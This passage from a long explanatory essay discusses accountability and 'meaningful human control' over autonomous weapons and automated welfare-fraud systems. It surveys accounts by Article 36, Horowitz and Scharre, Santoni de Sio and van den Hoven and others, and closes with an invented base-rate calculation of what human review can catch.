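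According to Renic and Schwarz, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller denies that these weapons decide anything and regards them as executing targeting rules set by humans. If he is right, the comparison with the sociopath fails, because the reasons that matter are the commander's, and she may have excellent ones. But her reasons concern rocket launchers in a valley. She can explain why she sent the munition there, but she has no reason for killing the drilling crew, because she never considered them. This part of the objection does not depend on treating the machine as a soldier with bad motives.

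### Killing by category

Renic and Schwarz are concerned with how systematic killing by an army affects people on both sides. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorization lets people leave the moral question to a superior. Routinization divides the work into small tasks, so the question seldom comes up. Dehumanization makes moral rules seem not to apply to the victims.

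One historical example Renic and Schwarz give is the American war in Vietnam, where commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead. This rewarded soldiers for killing, and many treated anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy. Another is the American drone programme, where, according to an intelligence source, analysts referred to a man they were following as a "selector" instead of using his name. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons make such habits worse because the software identifies a person from statistical patterns in data, and operators defer to results they have neither the time nor the knowledge to question. Renic and Schwarz expressly do not equate this with genocide.

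But humans took part at every stage in both examples. The history is therefore evidence against selecting people as targets quickly and by category, whether or not a human approves each strike. It applies to decision support systems as much as to autonomous weapons. Renic and Schwarz accept that human soldiers constantly fail to show restraint, but reply that a human, unlike a machine, can at least recognise when to stop. They continued the argument in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller.

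### One truck at three times of day

Proportionality is hard to settle in advance because, as Heyns points out, a target's value changes constantly during a conflict. Asaro adds that lives and military objectives have no fixed values that a programmer could look up, because soldiers partly settle those values as they make the judgment.

Suppose an army programs a munition to attack ammunition trucks if it estimates that no more than three civilians would die. The munition detects a truck parked beside a house where two people live, and both would probably die in the explosion.

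| Time | What is happening | How a commander might judge the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | The truck supplies three guns that are shelling a crowded town | Probably proportionate, because it would stop the shelling |
| 11 a.m. | Aircraft have destroyed the guns, and no others nearby can use the shells | Excessive, because two people would die for very little |
| 1 p.m. | New guns will arrive tonight, but the truck is due to leave at 2 p.m. on an empty road | Wrong to attack now, because waiting an hour would spare the two people |

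The truck and the house look the same each time, and the munition's rule permits all three attacks. An engineer could add a condition that the guns must still be firing, and another for the truck's departure. But each condition covers only a change that somebody foresaw, and nobody would have written one for the truck's crew sending word that they wanted to defect. Even with a complete list of facts, the engineer could not calculate how many civilian deaths the end of the shelling could justify, because the law sets no ratio between them.

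The example counts mainly against munitions that stay in the air for hours and against fixed limits on deaths that nobody revisits. It does not show that a human must approve every strike. If the commander assesses the situation at 9 a.m. and the munition can fly for only ten minutes, her judgment will probably still hold when the munition reaches the truck. Heyns mentions experts who would have commanders judge proportionality and machines do the rest. Two conscientious commanders might disagree about the 9 a.m. attack, so case-by-case judgment does not guarantee a single right answer.

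### Individual justice

A welfare agency also has to deal with facts that its designers did not foresee. Reuben Binns, who studies law and computing, discusses this in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. He argues that only human judgment can do this, because algorithms work by generalising.

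More data would not solve the problem, as the case of the farm worker with irregular earnings shows. The agency could add a field for seasonal work so that the model compares her with other seasonal workers instead of with all claimants, which may well be more accurate. But suppose her earnings jumped in May because a farmer who had been in hospital paid her two months' wages at once. The form has no box for this, and the training records contain too few similar cases for the model to learn from. A caseworker who phones her can hear the explanation, ask for the farmer's number and decide whether to believe her.

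The caseworker generalises too. She believes the farm worker partly because other farm workers have told her similar things, which makes the contrast less sharp than Binns's definition suggests. The practical difference is that she can ask an unplanned question and change her mind because of the answer. An automated system could also invite claimants to explain themselves, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give an unexpected explanation.

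Binns accepts that individual justice can conflict with consistency. If one caseworker believes the story about the hospital and a colleague doesn't, two people in the same position will receive different decisions.

### Where the caseworker's discretion went

When an agency automates its decisions, much of the caseworkers' discretion passes to the system's designers. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with citizens directly and have some freedom in applying the rules. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they enter data into a program that guides or determines the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff mostly build the system, answer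 questions and deal with objections.

The law may require a claimant to report her "income", but the system's designers have to decide how to calculate it. They could count wages when she earned them or when her employer paid them, and they could average them over a month or a year. A bad choice by the designers harms every claimant whose wages arrive late, not just the people in one caseworker's files, and they make that choice before any of those claimants has applied. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, the government calculated welfare debts from averaged annual income.

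Bovens and Zouridis saw advantages in the change, since software treats identical entries identically and leaves less room for an official's whims. But they worried that designers were in effect making law without the checks that apply to legislators. Publishing the decision rules would help, and so would a hardship clause that lets an official depart from them. Without such a clause, the clerk who hears the farm worker's story over the phone can't change the calculation, and the farm worker will never speak to the designers who could.

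### The case for machines

The most direct reply to these concerns compares machines with how people actually behave. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, software that checks each planned attack against coded versions of the law of war and the commander's orders, and blocks any that they prohibit. According to Paul Scharre's summary of Arkin's views, quoted in Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), Arkin argues that engineers could program weapons never to break the law of war.

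According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, Arkin asks only that autonomous weapons behave better than the average human soldier, and he bases his low estimate of soldiers' conduct mainly on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About one in ten of those troops admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking civilians or damaging their property.

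Heyns himself sets out much of the argument for machines. They don't rape or act from revenge, panic or prejudice. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot to save himself. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first, because losing it costs only money. Soldiers also make honest mistakes. Renic and Schwarz cite a study by Larry Lewis (2018) in which misidentification accounted for close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan.

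The evidence shows that soldiers often behave badly, but not that any existing autonomous weapon would do less harm. A fair comparison would need error rates for both under similar conditions. The machine's errors might also be of a different kind, such as attacking every drilling truck in a province rather than taking revenge for a dead friend. Heyns also warns that if the weapons make war easier to start, total deaths could rise even if each war kills fewer people.

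Asaro answers that an army with such accurate software could use it to advise soldiers. Flying drones remotely already removes much of the fear that leads to mistakes, without automating the decision to kill. Using software as an adviser makes sense while humans and machines make different errors. But if the software became more accurate than the soldiers it advised, people would die when soldiers wrongly overruled it. Asaro would have to accept some of those deaths to preserve human judgment, and the people who died would not have agreed to that. Purves and his co-authors avoid this result because they allow a large gain in safety to outweigh their objection.

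Case-by-case judgment also has a poor record in some civilian settings. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that a Colombian asylum applicant in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. The judges heard each case individually, as defenders of individual justice would want, but the result depended heavily on which judge heard it. Heller makes a similar point about combat, arguing that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a calm and perceptive soldier, while decades of psychological research show that fear, fatigue and bias distort people's decisions.

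*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) goes further and argues that states are obliged to use autonomous weapons once these obey the law of war as well as systems with a human in the loop do, because this would spare soldiers moral and psychological harm as well as physical danger. Heyns describes almost the opposite view, that someone ought to bear the moral burden of each death. A drone operator's guilt can't easily be both an injury the army should prevent and something he owes to the dead. One could say that the guilt is appropriate but that nobody should have to suffer it unnecessarily. The disagreement is then about whether the killing is any worse when nobody feels guilt over it.

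### Deliberating once, over a rule

Another reply is that people can deliberate carefully over a rule instead of over each case. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the values behind the rule of law support automating the formulation, administration and enforcement of law, including the law of war.

Rules set in advance have considerable advantages. A pilot may have ten seconds to decide and a caseworker ten minutes, but a committee can spend a year on a rule. It can hear from farmers and claimants' lawyers, test drafts on old cases and check whether one group suffers more errors than another. Citizens can read the rule and object to it before it harms anyone. Officials who must follow it can't favour their friends. Simpson and Müller's limit on a weapon's errors relies on such deliberation, since regulators decide in advance what risk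 civilians may face. The committee has thought about the people affected, but as members of a class.

How far this can replace individual attention depends on how much the members of the class differ in ways that matter. Incoming missiles hardly differ, so deliberating over each one would be pointless. Speeding drivers differ a little more, and a fixed fine with a right of appeal treats most of them fairly. In fraud investigations, the difference between a guilty claimant and an innocent one may lie in a detail the committee did not foresee. A rule can allow for this by letting people raise such details before it takes effect. An agency that writes to the farm worker and waits for her reply gets most of the consistency of a rule without ignoring her circumstances. The drilling crew has no chance to reply to a munition, so the army has to check before the launch or keep someone watching who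 can call off the strike.

### When nobody can give a reason

An accountability gap can also arise when nobody decides the individual case. Even if somebody deserves blame, nobody can give a reason for harming this particular person, because nobody formed one.

If the farm worker asks why her payments stopped, the agency can tell her that the model scored her at 0.83, that the threshold was 0.8 and that uneven earnings raised her score. This explains how the system produced its result, but she wanted to know why the agency believed that *she* had hidden income, and nobody there did believe it. The manager can justify the threshold and the designers can justify the use of earnings data, but none of them formed a view about her that she could challenge. If she proves that she did nothing wrong, they can reply that the score never meant certainty.

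Human decisions can be as hard to challenge as automated ones. A caseworker may invent a respectable reason for a decision she made out of dislike, and a pilot may not remember what he saw. Software keeps records, which Heyns also counts in the machines' favour, but if nobody judged the individual case, those records can't contain a person's reasons for the decision.

In the welfare case, an appeal can supply that judgment after the decision. An officer reads the file, phones the farmer and decides whether the farm worker was honest, and the agency then has a view about her that it can defend or withdraw. This works only if the officer is allowed to depart from the score and has time to look beyond it. An inquiry into the deaths at the well can establish why the commander launched the munition, how the software mistook a mast for launch tubes, and that the drillers should not have been killed,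 but it cannot undo the strike.

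## What would count as meaningful human control

People must exercise any control over a weapon before it explodes. Diplomats and campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", which means enough control for the outcome to reflect human reasons and for a human to be answerable for it. A commander who picks a valley and launches a munition over it has some control, as does a caseworker who approves every output of a fraud-detection model, but they disagree about whether either has enough.

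### A phrase from a dispute about British policy

Article 36 coined the phrase in an April 2013 paper on British policy. A defence minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be only a small technical step to let a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system could properly assess the rules of war. Article 36 pointed out that the minister's promise excluded very little, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. It asked Britain to commit itself to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with at least these requirements:

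- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason why any particular object has come up as a target.
- **Action:** a human takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the results.

One attack may include several targets. But on this account, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. In November 2013, Article 36 raised the question of where control stops being meaningful at UN talks in Geneva, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*.

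People soon shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that without the last three words, some people might mean control over the weapon as a whole and others control over how it selects and strikes targets. For example, a general who can ground a fleet of drones controls the weapons but may have no influence over any particular attack.

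Article 36 (2016) later derived the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, does not control the attack in any substantial sense. Meaningful control must therefore involve more than this, but the premises don't establish how much more. Elsewhere, Article 36 asks for legal decision-making and "deliberative moral reasoning" by humans for each attack. Taken literally, much of ordinary warfare would fail this standard. A soldier who bursts into a room has a fraction of a second to decide whether the man inside is armed, so any deliberation must have come from the officers who planned the raid.

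### Three elements drawn from existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, start from how armed forces already fight. They argue that if a definition requires a kind of control that has hardly ever existed in war, it cannot help us see what is new about autonomy.

They mark out the range with two extreme cases. Someone sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but without meaningful control. At the other extreme, a soldier kills an enemy with a sword. Most modern attacks fall in between. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers to identify it, and another computer steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre still regard the pilot as in control, because he combines the display with what he knows about the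 weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. They conclude that meaningful control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained the operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

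In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, called for full awareness of the target area and a means of stopping an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reject this standard as too strict. They argue that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that meaningful control does not require the ability to recall a weapon, since even a thrown rock cannot be recalled.

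Flight time weakens the comparison with the rock. A rock lands within seconds, so little can change on the way, but a munition that circles for two hours may encounter something that was not there when the commander launched it. The second component could rule out such a flight, since her information might not stay accurate that long, but Horowitz and Scharre do not specify how much information is enough. They also leave open whether control must apply to each attack or can operate at the level of the rules of engagement.

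No single person has to know everything. In a planned air strike, staff officers and lawyers may choose the target and a pilot may drop the bomb, and each answers for their own part. Armies do work this way, but it brings back the problem of many hands. In the case of the misfiled notice about the drilling crew, each officer could have had good reason to trust the others while nobody put the facts together. Article 36 therefore adds that knowledge of the aim, the technology and the surroundings must be brought together somewhere, so that an informed judgment is possible.

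### Tracking: whether the system responds to the right reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, begin by asking when a person controls their own action in the way that moral responsibility requires. They take their answer from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call this "guidance control", which has two conditions.

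The process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, if there were a strong reason to act differently, the process would register it and produce a different action. An agoraphobic woman may see someone in danger on the street and know that she ought to help, but be unable to leave the house because her phobia has made her behaviour unresponsive to that reason.

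The process must also be the person's own, meaning that she sees that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame her for them. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she can't blame the coin, because she decided to rely on it.

On this theory, a person can be responsible for an action even though it has ordinary causes, and some of those causes can involve a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its software and its operators as a single decision process and adapt each of the theory's conditions to it.

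Responsiveness to reasons here means *tracking*, which requires that a system's behaviour would change with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you turn on a tennis final and see the favourite win. In fact rain has stopped play and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which he also won. Later the match resumes and he wins again. Your belief that he is champion is true, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so it does not track the result.

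For a strike on a building, tracking requires the following:

1. If children were inside, the system would detect them.
2. If no children were inside, it would not report any.
3. If the facts, or the commander's moral reasons, changed in a way that made the strike wrong, the system's behaviour would change too.

The test concerns what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to pass it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well. Researchers found that it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a munition that mistakes a drilling truck's folded mast for launch tubes will perform perfectly on a test range that has no drilling trucks.

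A system can satisfy the tracking condition without following its operator's wishes, because the relevant reasons may be those of legislators or designers. An automated car, for example, should obey the traffic laws whatever its driver thinks of them. Tracking also does not make a system good. If a commander who wants to carry out an unlawful attack knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, the weapon is responding to her reasons, and she is culpable.

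It can be hard to decide whose reasons count. Suppose the benefit agency's managers mainly want to fill their investigators' time with files that look suspicious. The fraud model may track that aim closely. But if the relevant reason for stopping a payment is that this claimant hid income, the model fails to track it in the farm worker's case, because an honest and a dishonest worker with the same pattern of earnings would get the same score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which reasons matter. The condition is still useful because an organisation that applies it must state what its system should respond to.

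### Tracing: whether someone understands the system and their own role

The second condition, *tracing*, develops the idea that a process must be the person's own. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to systems that many people build and use. At least one of those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold him or her responsible for those effects.

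The same person must both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. No one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. Champagne and Tonkens propose a volunteer who agrees to take the blame for a weapon, but her agreement does not satisfy tracing if she has no way of understanding how the weapon works.

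This lets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between two others. Asaro wants a human to decide shortly before each attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough, because commanders who follow them will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and commanders who ignore them are plainly at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control events from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that a procedure gives anyone the understanding it calls for, since ordering a general to consider something does not give her the time or knowledge to do so. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what she would have to weigh before each use, including the weapon's explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether her staff could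 shut it down at once, whether the enemy could hack it and how well its operators are trained.

The tracing condition has a loophole because it requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" the system. An army could claim to meet it by giving a commander a thick manual, whether or not she has read it. To have any force, the condition must require that she had a realistic opportunity to learn what mattered.

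### Turning the conditions into checks

Tracking and tracing are hard for an engineer to build or an inspector to check. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), by a Delft group that includes van den Hoven, proposes four properties that are more practical. One of its examples closely resembles the benefit system. Job applicants record answers to set questions, and software scores their words, voices and facial expressions. Its makers trained it on interviews with the employer's current staff and their annual appraisals. The employer sets a pass mark, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

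**A moral operating domain.** Makers of automated cars already specify the roads and weather in which a car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify what a system *ought* to do, as distinct from what it can do. For the hiring software, this means considering applicants' interest in presenting themselves in their own way as well as the employer's interest in attracting more of them. A benefit agency might let its model choose whom to telephone but never let it stop a payment.

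The people and the software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If "creativity" means one thing to the employer and something else in the training data, the scores will mislead everyone. The same problem arises in a welfare office when the staff and the software define "income" differently.

**Ability and authority that match responsibility.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from research on human-machine systems:

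ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A manager who has the final say over hiring but simply signs the software's list has authority without that ability. An agency therefore cannot create control just by giving a caseworker final authority. It must also give her the time and information to use it, or stop holding her responsible for the result.

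**Links between machine actions and human choices.** Anyone who makes a morally important choice about the system should know that they are responsible for what the software does as a result. An investigator should be able to readily trace a harm back to the human choices that led to it. For the drilling crew, this would mean keeping the supplier's test results and a record of the software version outside the munition.

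Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral boundaries will stay blurred, and that checking them takes judgment rather than a yes-or-no test.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person who watches the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she meets four conditions:

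- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none, and neither does a right to object if her employer routinely ignores objections.
- **Access to knowledge:** she knows enough about the situation, the risk and what would reduce it. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
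- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions might meet the other conditions and use his position to reject good applicants.

In their view, someone with causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for that part of the job. They consider an overseer effective if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

Suppose an agency gives a caseworker so little time that she cannot understand the files she approves. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, she is not an effective overseer, and she is not responsible for the errors she fails to catch. The agency therefore cannot present her as its safeguard and then blame her for missing those errors. Overseers may sense this lack of responsibility themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants in an experiment felt less connected to a drone crash if they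 had had no meaningful choice.

The conditions also suggest practical changes. An agency could have caseworkers form their own view of a file before they see the score, because seeing a high score draws their attention to whatever supports it. It could also train them on files the model is known to have got wrong. It should avoid giving one person conflicting jobs, such as checking hiring software for unfairness while having to invite only the candidates who look best. Accountability measures can also backfire, since a caseworker who must write a report every time she overrules the software may stop overruling it.

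Other researchers have tried to quantify control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted score for how well a state can understand a cyber weapon (0.25), predict it (0.25), override it (0.30), intervene in time (0.10) and audit it afterwards (0.10). The paper calls these weights illustrative and reports finding no published basis for them. Because the parts are added together, a weapon with zero for timely intervention and full marks for everything else would score 0.90, although an override is useless if nobody has time to use it. Sterz and colleagues avoid this problem by making each of their conditions necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another.

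### Limits on targets, area, time and number of strikes

It is much easier to check where a weapon may fly, and for how long, than what the officer using it understands. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes judging whether a weapon is under meaningful human control by time, geography and discernment. The ICRC's proposed limits also cover the type of target and the number of strikes.

The ICRC wants these limits so that commanders can judge each strike in advance. Article 36 likewise reasons that a larger area or a longer flight means less control. It applies this comparison only to equally complex places, since a wide stretch of open sea may still be easier to predict than a small town.

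Suppose six civilian trucks an hour use the road through a valley, and each has a 1 percent chance of matching a munition's profile for troop carriers. The munition will encounter about one truck in ten minutes and about twelve in two hours. If no troop carrier comes along first, the chance that at least one civilian truck sets it off within two hours is about 11 percent. With a second road just as busy, that chance rises to about 21 percent, with the same software throughout.

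A limit on the number of strikes guards against repeated errors. Twenty munitions that share a faulty target profile could hit 20 drilling trucks. If the commander has to examine the result of the first strike before allowing a second, the fault may kill one crew instead of many. Article 36 would require a new human judgment before a machine moves from one attack to another. It worries that armies will otherwise define "attack" so broadly that a single approval covers a whole campaign.

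Limits on an automated system do not ensure that the people using it exercise judgment. A badly informed commander can respect every limit and still launch a weapon at the wrong area. A welfare agency cannot narrow its class of targets as an army can, but it could halt its software after 50 benefit suspensions until someone has checked a sample. This would catch a major fault early.

### The two examples compared

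Two hypothetical cases show where the accounts differ. In the first, the munition that searches for troop carriers flies for two hours over a valley that scouts surveyed that morning. The commander is well trained, understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, but she can't call it back. In the second, a caseworker at the welfare office must approve every suspension, but she sees only the score, has three minutes for each file, and her managers count how many she closes. Most of the accounts were written for weapons, so the last column applies them to the welfare case by analogy.

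| Account | Munition | Benefit system |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 in 2013 | Doubtful: the commander knows the valley, but not why the software picks a particular vehicle | Fails: the caseworker acts without adequate information |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the testing was sound and she knows enough to judge the launch lawful | Fails: her decisions are not informed |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes tracing, but fails tracking if a crew might surrender during the flight | Fails tracking for honest people with uneven earnings; passes tracing only if someone else understands the model and accepts responsibility |
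| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Fails after launch, because nobody can correct its behaviour | Fails: her responsibility exceeds her ability |
| Sterz and colleagues | No effective overseer after launch | Fails: she lacks knowledge, and the targets weaken her motive to look for it |
| Limits on use | Passes if the valley and the two hours are narrow enough | Unclear: a cap on suspensions would contain errors but not prevent them |

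The caseworker is formally in the loop, but she has meaningful control under hardly any of the accounts, because her position is similar to that of the person with the light bulb. The accounts disagree about the munition, mainly over whether control has to last until impact. Horowitz and Scharre think a well-informed launch can be enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people to be able to influence a system throughout its operation. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whether control must last until impact depends on how likely the morally important facts are to change during the flight.

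Suppose the agency abolishes the caseworker's signature and has the software write to each flagged claimant and wait six weeks. An official reads every reply and has enough time and the power to cancel the suspension. Payments stop automatically only for people who don't answer. The farm worker's explanation can now change the result, so the new system tracks the relevant reasons better, even though humans approve fewer suspensions and it looks worse if we count signatures. It still fails a claimant who is in hospital and never opens the letter.

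### Whether the idea is too vague

Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that renames a problem while appearing to solve it. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that governments agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but agree on nothing further. Even supporters of the requirement disagree about what it entails.

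Article 36 replies to critics of the word "meaningful" that "appropriate", which American policy uses, and "sufficient" are just as vague until someone says what they require. It argues that "meaningful" marks the point that governments still have to negotiate. Sterz and colleagues defend some vagueness even in a finished definition, because a rule precise enough for one system can be wrong for another. A factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions tool may need only a person who can disregard its advice.

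The law already relies on vague standards such as "excessive" civilian harm, so vagueness alone is a poor reason to reject a requirement for meaningful human control. A more serious problem arises if an army or supplier decides privately what counts as meaningful for its own system, because the requirement then restrains nobody. Someone else needs to decide, before the system is used, what control it requires.

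### Five purposes under one name

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023) thinks a more basic problem is that people ask for human control for different reasons. She identifies five, each of which puts the human in a different place.

If the purpose of human control is *safety and precision*, the human belongs wherever testing shows that he or she reduces errors. If it is *responsibility and accountability*, the human can be placed more freely, and even an arbitrary assignment may do if it is clear. Critics of autonomous weapons usually take *morality and dignity* to require a human at the last step before a death. *Democratic engagement and consent* concern the people affected, who need, for example, to understand a parole score well enough to challenge it. Sometimes an organisation wants *institutional stability*, and then the appearance of control may be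 enough. For example, a backup driver might reassure pedestrians without making an automated car safer.

People want human control for different purposes, which explains much of the disagreement about the munition. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness in terms of reducing risk, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to preserve responsibility. These purposes can conflict. If tests showed that human approval made strikes less accurate, someone who cared only about safety would remove it, while someone who cared about dignity would keep it.

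A supporter of meaningful human control can reply that one arrangement often serves several purposes. A caseworker who has time to telephone claimants will catch errors, give the agency reasons it can defend and allow people to object. Davidovic accepts that a single demand may have more than one purpose, but argues that organisations should name their purposes so that we can tell whether the arrangement serves them. The hurried caseworker does little for safety, responsibility or consent, though she may reassure the public. Davidovic does not decide whether reassurance is a good reason to involve a human, but an agency that wants it should not be allowed to describe it as protection against mistakes.

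### Whether it would forbid useful defences

At least 30 countries have human-supervised weapons that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, according to Horowitz and Scharre. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) mentions systems that protect vehicles from rockets and ships from several missiles at once. If meaningful control required a person to consider each shot, crews would have to switch off a defence that could save their lives.

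Horowitz and Scharre argue that people control weapons with some autonomy by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate the weapons, and monitoring them so that they can switch them off. Article 36 describes a similar argument, that people exercise control by understanding what triggers the sensor and deciding where and for how long it operates. It warns that without a definition of meaningful control, armies could extend this reasoning step by step to weapons with far more autonomy.

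How much human control a defensive system needs depends partly on how likely it is to hit something innocent. A ship's gun is a good candidate for automatic fire because few innocent objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. A system that shoots at slower aircraft near a civilian air route may be just as defensive, but its operators need tighter limits and more time to check targets.

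*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) recommends replacing the term "control" with "command", arguing that direct oversight and intervention conflict with the benefits of autonomy. The new term may relieve that tension, but a commander still has to know what she is ordering. In *Who is controlling whom?*, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) consider the reverse case, in which AI controls humans in security decisions. A simple example would be a rifle that locked when its sensors detected a red cross. The lock might stop a frightened soldier from shooting a medic, but someone would still have to be accountable if it failed, or if it disabled the rifle while an enemy was taking aim.

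## A calculation of what human review can catch

Under most accounts of meaningful control, a hurried caseworker who sees only a score has very little control. These accounts do not predict how many of the software's mistakes she would catch, or how many would remain if she had more time. An agency can estimate both numbers from a few rates. The example below and all its numbers are invented.

### Why most of the flags are wrong

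Suppose an agency scores one million people, of whom 1,000 have committed fraud. Its software flags 90 percent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. A caseworker reviews every flag. She clears half of the people flagged wrongly, but also mistakenly clears 10 percent of the flagged fraudsters.

| Stage | Fraudsters | Honest people | Share who are fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|
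| Scored | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the software | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Still flagged after review | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |

The software flags 10,890 people, but only 900 of them are fraudsters, because the *base rate*, the share of true cases in the population, is low. Honest people outnumber fraudsters by 999 to 1, so the 1 percent of honest people who are wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90 percent of fraudsters who are caught. The supplier could truthfully advertise that its software classifies 99 percent of people correctly, although software that flagged nobody would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

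To find the share of flags that are right, divide the true flags by all the flags. If π is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the software catches and *q* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *s*π / (*s*π + *q*(1 − π))

It is easier to add the caseworker if we work with odds. Let *c* be the share of false flags she catches and *b* the share of true flags she wrongly clears:

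odds that a remaining flag is right = π/(1 − π) × *s*/*q* × (1 − *b*)/(1 − *c*)

The odds start at 1 to 999. The software's flag multiplies them by 90 and the caseworker's review by only 1.8, which brings them to about 0.16 to 1, a probability of about 14 percent. For most of the remaining flags to be right, she would have to catch about 92 percent of the false ones without wrongly clearing any more of the true ones.

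*The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) applies the same arithmetic to iBorderCtrl, a European research project whose lie detector for border crossings caught 73.66 percent of liars in a test and wrongly flagged 24.45 percent of honest travellers. If 5 percent of travellers lie, the rate behind the paper's figures, true flags make up 3.68 percent of all travellers and false flags 23.23 percent, so about 14 percent of flags are correct. The base rate is much higher than in the invented example, but the test is much less accurate.

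Reviewers often misunderstand such figures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80 percent of breast cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women. If 1 percent of women screened have cancer, only about 7 percent of those who test positive do. Many people, including doctors, say that a woman who tests positive has an 80 percent chance of having cancer. An agency that tells its caseworkers the software catches 90 percent of fraud should expect some of them to conclude that a flagged claimant is 90 percent likely to be guilty.

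### What changes the base rate

Scoring fewer people can help more than reviewing the flags. If the agency had reason to believe that all 1,000 fraudsters were among 10,000 particular claimants, and scored only those, the same software would produce 900 true flags and 90 false ones. About 91 percent of the flags would be right before anyone reviewed them. The ICRC's limits on where weapons may operate can raise the base rate in the same way.

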